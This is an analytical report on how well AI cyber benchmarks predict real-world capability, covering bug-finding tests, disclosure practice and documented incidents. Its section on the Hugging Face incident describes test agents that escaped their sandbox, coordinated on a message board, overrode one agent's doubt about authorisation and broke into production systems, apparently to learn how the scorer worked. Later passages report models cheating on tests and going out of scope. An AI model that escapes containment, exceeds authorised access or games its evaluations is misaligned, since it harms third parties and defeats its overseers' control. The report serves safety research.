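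The clearest sceptical case is curl, a download tool whose code many people and several AI scanners had already checked. One of Mythos Preview's five findings was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities. It could also mean that curl had very few bugs left, or that it had many that none of the tools could find.

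Carlini and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving both models the same number of tries in a test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. That gap is much smaller than the difference in working exploits on Firefox 147. However, the runs may have used different amounts of computing, and not every crash is a security flaw.

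Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding bugs are fewer false reports and better judgement of which bugs matter. Both may come from its skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a bug is real. If so, a test of exploit development also helps predict how useful a model's bug reports will be.

### Inserted and real bugs in one contest

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge combined inserted bugs with real ones. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers inserted 63 bugs, most of them written by hand and based on old flaws so that no model could have seen them (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). The rest of the code was real, so the systems could also find flaws that nobody had put there. Eight of the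 48 scored challenges had no inserted bug.

A system earned points for an input that made the program misbehave, and more for a patch. Inaccurate submissions reduced its score, but a system that was right half the time lost only 6%. This encouraged teams to submit findings they were unsure of, without rewarding guessing in bulk.

| | Inserted bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 63 | Unknown |
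| Found | 54 | 18 |
| Patches | 43 | 11 |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 86% of the inserted bugs in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The 86% is based on 63 inserted bugs, a count DARPA corrected from 70.

The inserted bugs make it possible to estimate how many real ones were there. If both kinds were equally easy to find, the systems would have found the same share of each:

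real bugs present ≈ 18 / (54/63) = 21

That would mean the systems missed only three. But the estimate of 21 is closer to a minimum, because the real bugs had survived years of testing by maintainers and fuzzers and were probably harder to find than the inserted ones. If a real bug was only a tenth as likely to be found as an inserted one, there were about 210 real bugs.

The contest also offers a small test of whether success on inserted bugs carries over to real ones. According to DARPA, the systems patched inserted bugs about equally well in C and Java. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams found 12 real bugs in Java and produced 11 patches, but patched none of the six they found in C. They had patched about 80% of the inserted bugs they found, and at that rate six failures in a row would be very unlikely. Six bugs are too few to show why the systems did worse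 in C, but the results on inserted bugs greatly overstated how well they would patch these real ones.

### Searching for an unknown number of bugs

Outside such contests, usually no one can tell what share of the bugs a model found. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that lists of known bugs do not solve this problem, because a model gets no credit for finding a real bug that isn't on the list. It instead measures how much of a program's code an agent can reach.

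Their test has two parts. In the first, an agent must write an input that makes a real program take a particular path through its code. A fuzzer has already found such an input, so the task has a solution and a program can mark it. In the second, the agent starts from the inputs that a fuzzer collected in 72 hours, and has another 12 hours to reach new code and look for bugs. The researchers ran five models in this second part, on 11 programs:

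| Model | Set paths reached, with feedback | Share of remaining code reached | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 55.0% | 31% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 29% | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.0% | 30% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.0% | 28% | 2 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 30.0% | 25% | 0 |

The five models rank in the same order on the set tasks as they do by bugs found, apart from one tie. The two rankings would match this closely by chance only about one time in 60. This is some of the best public evidence that a closed test can predict discovery in real software, though the tasks come from real programs and not from contests. The study is small, and half of its 18 detections were in one program, QuickJS. Some of the bugs may have no security effect, and the bug search used a preview version of Qwen3.8 Max.

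Reaching code is an imperfect substitute for finding flaws in it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that fuzzers had run the line containing a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg more than five million times without detecting it. A test that scored only coverage would have given the fuzzers full credit for that line.

Together the five models found 13 distinct bugs, and at least eight of them were each found by only one model. When independent searches find mostly different bugs, many more probably remain.

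### Frozen snapshots

Each success on FrontierCyber uses up part of the benchmark, because Irregular reports the bugs that are found to the companies concerned, and a reported bug can no longer test discovery. Keeping the bugs secret would preserve the test but leave the software's users exposed.

Irregular deals with changing software by taking snapshots. A snapshot records the challenges, software versions, objectives and scoring rules in use at one time. Irregular compares models only if they run on the same snapshot at the same time. It would not compare a June run with a September run, even on the same snapshot, because information published in between could make the challenges easier.

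Each new snapshot may be easier or harder than the last, which makes it hard to track progress over several years. OpenAI has the same problem with its newer browser bugs. Evaluators can partly solve it by rerunning an older model on each new snapshot. If Sol solved 15% of one snapshot and 20% of the next under the same conditions, the second would probably be easier, and evaluators could allow for that when judging a newer model. This works only while the developer keeps the older model available.

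### Outside graders and delayed publication

A program can check whether an agent has recovered a flag, but often not whether a bug report is correct. Memory errors are the easiest to confirm because standard tools detect them reliably. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 Firefox bugs Anthropic reported after using Opus 4.6 were real. Mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login check that someone can bypass, don't cause a crash, so a person has to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw. People also disagree about how to classify reports. Epoch AI counted four false positives among the curl findings, while Garrity counted three, plus a real bug that wasn't a vulnerability.

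When the goal is an exploit, a program that the agent cannot touch can grade the attempt. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in a test with 72 known flaws in AI agent software. The agent can read the source code but must attack a separate running copy, and an outside program checks whether the attack worked. The test also scores discovery and exploitation separately. Because the flaws are public, an agent might succeed by remembering them, but an evaluator could use the same setup with new flaws.

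Outside experts are the better choice for judging bug reports, but how they choose the reports matters as much as their independence. Anthropic's six firms reviewed 6,376 findings, mostly the ones that looked most serious. A random sample of 400 of the 37,966 candidates would have been enough to estimate the share of real bugs to within about five percentage points. The experts could also compare models fairly if they didn't know which model had produced each report.

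Even after experts confirm a bug, the evaluator can't describe it publicly until users have had time to install a fix. Anthropic allows up to 90 days for a patch and about 45 more before it publishes the details. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the full description. Changing the description would change the code, so when Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that it has not rewritten them. The ledger of these hashes had 7,349 entries in November.

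A hash proves that a description existed on a certain date, but not that the bug was serious, that the model found it without help, or that the evaluator reported failures as well as successes. To cover those points, the evaluator could also publish hashes of the target list, budget and scoring rules before the first run, and later release the results for every target. Readers could then calculate a success rate from all the runs, including those that found nothing. AISI plans to track how well AI finds vulnerabilities in real-world systems, and a public body like it could apply the same rules to every developer's models.

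## What AI agents have done outside tests

Even tests on current software only predict how AI agents will perform against systems that people depend on. Since late 2025, researchers have been able to compare test scores with a few real events.

People's involvement in these events varied widely. In autonomous exploitation, an AI agent chooses a real system, finds a way in and carries out the attack without a person approving the steps. In an AI-assisted attack, a person chooses the target, approves steps or carries out part of the attack, even if the AI does most of the work. The AI's share of the work can be misleading, because a person who spends ten minutes approving a plan may supply judgement that the AI lacks.

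### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known bugs. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some agents escaped the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the event a "warning shot".

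METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model ran roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the other 5%.

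The agents used zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, at two stages. They first exploited one in a package server, a commercial product that OpenAI let them use to install software, to reach the internet. Later they exploited others in the way Hugging Face processed datasets. They also relied on 14 Hugging Face user credentials that were openly visible online. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, which process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

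No person directed the attack, so it counts as autonomous exploitation. When one agent paused, questioning whether running code on Hugging Face's systems was authorised, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The conditions were unusual, though, because OpenAI had told the agents to develop exploits, switched off its safety filters and given some agents far more computing power than its products allow. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, so the attack is weak evidence about what one agent can do.

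The models apparently broke in to pass the test. OpenAI (2026) first said that they did it to get the solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly broke in to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already found a way to produce the flags but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

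METR's explanation is based on about 1,300 transcripts and is probably the better one for the agents on the message board. However, the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for most of the reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Tasks that may have no solution contributed to the attack. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some runs on these tasks included zero-day exploits against production software, which were the strongest evidence of ability in the whole evaluation. The score would have left them out, because a run on an unsolvable task normally counts as a failure.

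### Whether the scores gave warning

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The card and Irregular's accompanying assessment give these results for Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own CTF tasks | 96.7% |
| AISI's expert CTF tasks | 95.0% |
| The Last Ones, a simulated company network | Completed in 7 of 10 attempts |
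| Doing Life, a network with more defences | Never completed, but reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts |
| FrontierCyber, current real software (an earlier version of the suite) | 19 of 197 challenges |
| OpenAI's long search for flaws in hardened software | No complete exploit |

The tests on real software provided more specific evidence of risk than the two CTF scores. Irregular reported that Sol found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database that would typically take an experienced practitioner several days to find and exploit.

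In another challenge, Sol had to escape from a restricted environment, much as the agents did in July. It found a fix that the software's developers had added 55 minutes before the test began, used it to identify the flaw, and escaped about four hours into the test. Even so, Irregular judged Sol weak against hardened targets and unreliable at carrying out whole operations.

That assessment fits what Sol did in July. Its agents reproduced an exploit that the research model had already used, and copied some private data. One of them tried to get wider access to Hugging Face's machines but was denied. Sol's part in the attack does not clearly contradict OpenAI's earlier rating of High but not Critical.

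OpenAI appears to have published no cyber scores from before the attack for the research model, which did most of the damage, so it is harder to tell whether any test score predicted its abilities. OpenAI says the model was similar in scale to Sol and trained for persistence and for working with other agents. In July, OpenAI argued that the incident showed that the abilities AISI had measured in Sol apply in real settings. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the research model, not Sol, led the attack.

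In June, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. According to OpenAI, AISI found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of AISI's cyber test samples. These results are relevant to whether a model might try to break into a company without being asked, but they provide little evidence about whether it could succeed.

A more capable model can be less likely to attack off-limits systems. In response to the incident, OpenAI built a test in which agents faced ExploitGym's hardest tasks and could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol tried to attack the off-limits targets in 56% of runs, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had worked on this specific behaviour, so Astra's result may not hold in situations its developers did not foresee.

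The clearest warnings were earlier events on OpenAI's own systems, where agents exploited flaws in real software. Agents in a training run got onto the internet in late May through a flaw in the package server. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another, previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to that server. A monitoring alert the next day led staff to the activity, but they let the run continue. After the server failed in early July, cyber tests stopped until 7 July, the day before the new escape began.

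In an AISI exercise that began on 25 July, agents had to capture a flag on simulated networks, and the instructions put several systems out of bounds. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the permitted scope. Sol was responsible for two, and another company's models for the other 17.

### Attacks that people directed

The best-documented malicious campaign is older and involved more human control. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic, which considers the group Chinese state-sponsored, detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

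Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, finding flaws, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to start an attack, whether to use stolen credentials and what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The attack was AI-assisted by the definition above, although Anthropic described it as carried out largely without human intervention.

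Anthropic reports no zero-day in a software product. The attackers relied mostly on open-source security tools, and the flaws Claude found were in the targets' own systems, where a common mistake can be enough to let an attacker in. Claude also claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic saw this need for checking as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A CTF evaluator catches a false claim immediately because the flag is wrong, but an attacker may waste hours on one.

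A case from May 2026 did involve a new bug. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says it found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop, the first such case it had identified. The flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a widely used open-source administration tool, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google may have stopped them in time. People planned the attack, and it is unclear how much of the discovery was the AI's own work.

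| Event | Who chose the target | What the AI did | New flaw in a product or service | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People | Most of the tactical work | None reported | Claude, version not stated |
| Planned mass attack, 2026 | People | Helped to find and exploit a flaw | Yes | Not identified |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | AI agents | The whole attack | Yes, several | A research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |

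Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, and an operation run by Chinese undergraduates to produce exploits. Anthropic argues that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. These cases show how widely attackers now use AI, but they are not evidence of autonomous exploitation because people still ran the operations.

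Anthropic has also studied accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 of its observations fit existing categories in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This suggests that attackers mostly use AI for familiar kinds of work, though they may still have exploited new bugs, because an exploit for a new bug can fit an existing category. Anthropic also notes that ATT&CK has no entry for using AI to run a whole attack, which distinguishes the most dangerous users.

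### Why capability and harm diverge

Attackers often don't need the skills that the hardest tests measure. The security writer Adrian Sanabria argued in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026) that opportunistic attackers still have plenty of ways in through flaws several years old, and he reported no sign yet of a rise in zero-day use. The Google case shows that some criminals do want zero-days, but one case does not establish a trend.

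An invented example shows how little a better zero-day score may change in the short term. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into a company with a stolen password or an old flaw, and a separate 5% chance of getting in with a zero-day. The chance that at least one of these works is:

1 − (0.70 × 0.95) = 33.5%

If a new model doubles the zero-day chance to 10%, the total rises only to 37%. But if the company guards its passwords and installs patches quickly, so that the ordinary methods work 1% of the time, the same improvement raises the total from about 6% to 11%. Skill with zero-days therefore matters most against well-defended targets, which are the targets OpenAI's Critical level concerns.

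An AI agent can also do more harm than people would expect from a modest test score. Claude Sonnet 4, which was available during the 2025 espionage campaign, solved only 35% of the Cybench puzzles in the university network study. Anthropic does not say which version the attackers used, but no Claude model of that period was close to solving every puzzle. The attackers could try many organisations at once with little human work, and they needed only a few successes. An agent that succeeds against 2% of its targets would break into about 20 organisations out of 1,000.

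Safeguards can keep a very capable model from doing much harm, so a lack of known attacks with such a model is weak evidence that it could not carry them out. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that its production scaffold and instructions cut attacks on surrounding infrastructure to less than 1% of their previous rate. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

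Restrictions of this kind do not cover models that anyone can download. In the second round of Booz Allen's test, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 sometimes gained full control of a Windows network, according to Sanabria's reading of the published charts. Sanabria assumes that nobody was defending the network. Sanabria also notes that the missing cost figures matter, because a criminal with cheaper options may not find an expensive attack worthwhile.

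### What incident records leave out

Nobody can calculate a success rate from incident records, because they don't list failed attempts the way a benchmark lists failed tasks. Victims may also not notice an attack or may keep it private, and a developer can see only how people use its own models. Anthropic's study of banned accounts covers 832 cases, but these are only the accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*. The most careful attackers are probably the least likely to appear in such records.

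Identifying the model involved is also hard. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it recognised the work of an AI agent but did not know which model was used. OpenAI made the connection four days later, after an alert on its systems led it to credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. If a criminal had run a downloaded model on private machines, no developer would have had records to compare.

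According to The Decoder, METR argues that investigators need to establish the conditions of an incident, the safeguards in place and how the agents' reasoning developed, as well as which model was involved. Outsiders depend on the developer for most of this information. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that any important removals are marked.

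The Hugging Face attack is the easiest known event to compare with earlier test scores, but the published scores cover only the model used by about 5% of the agents.
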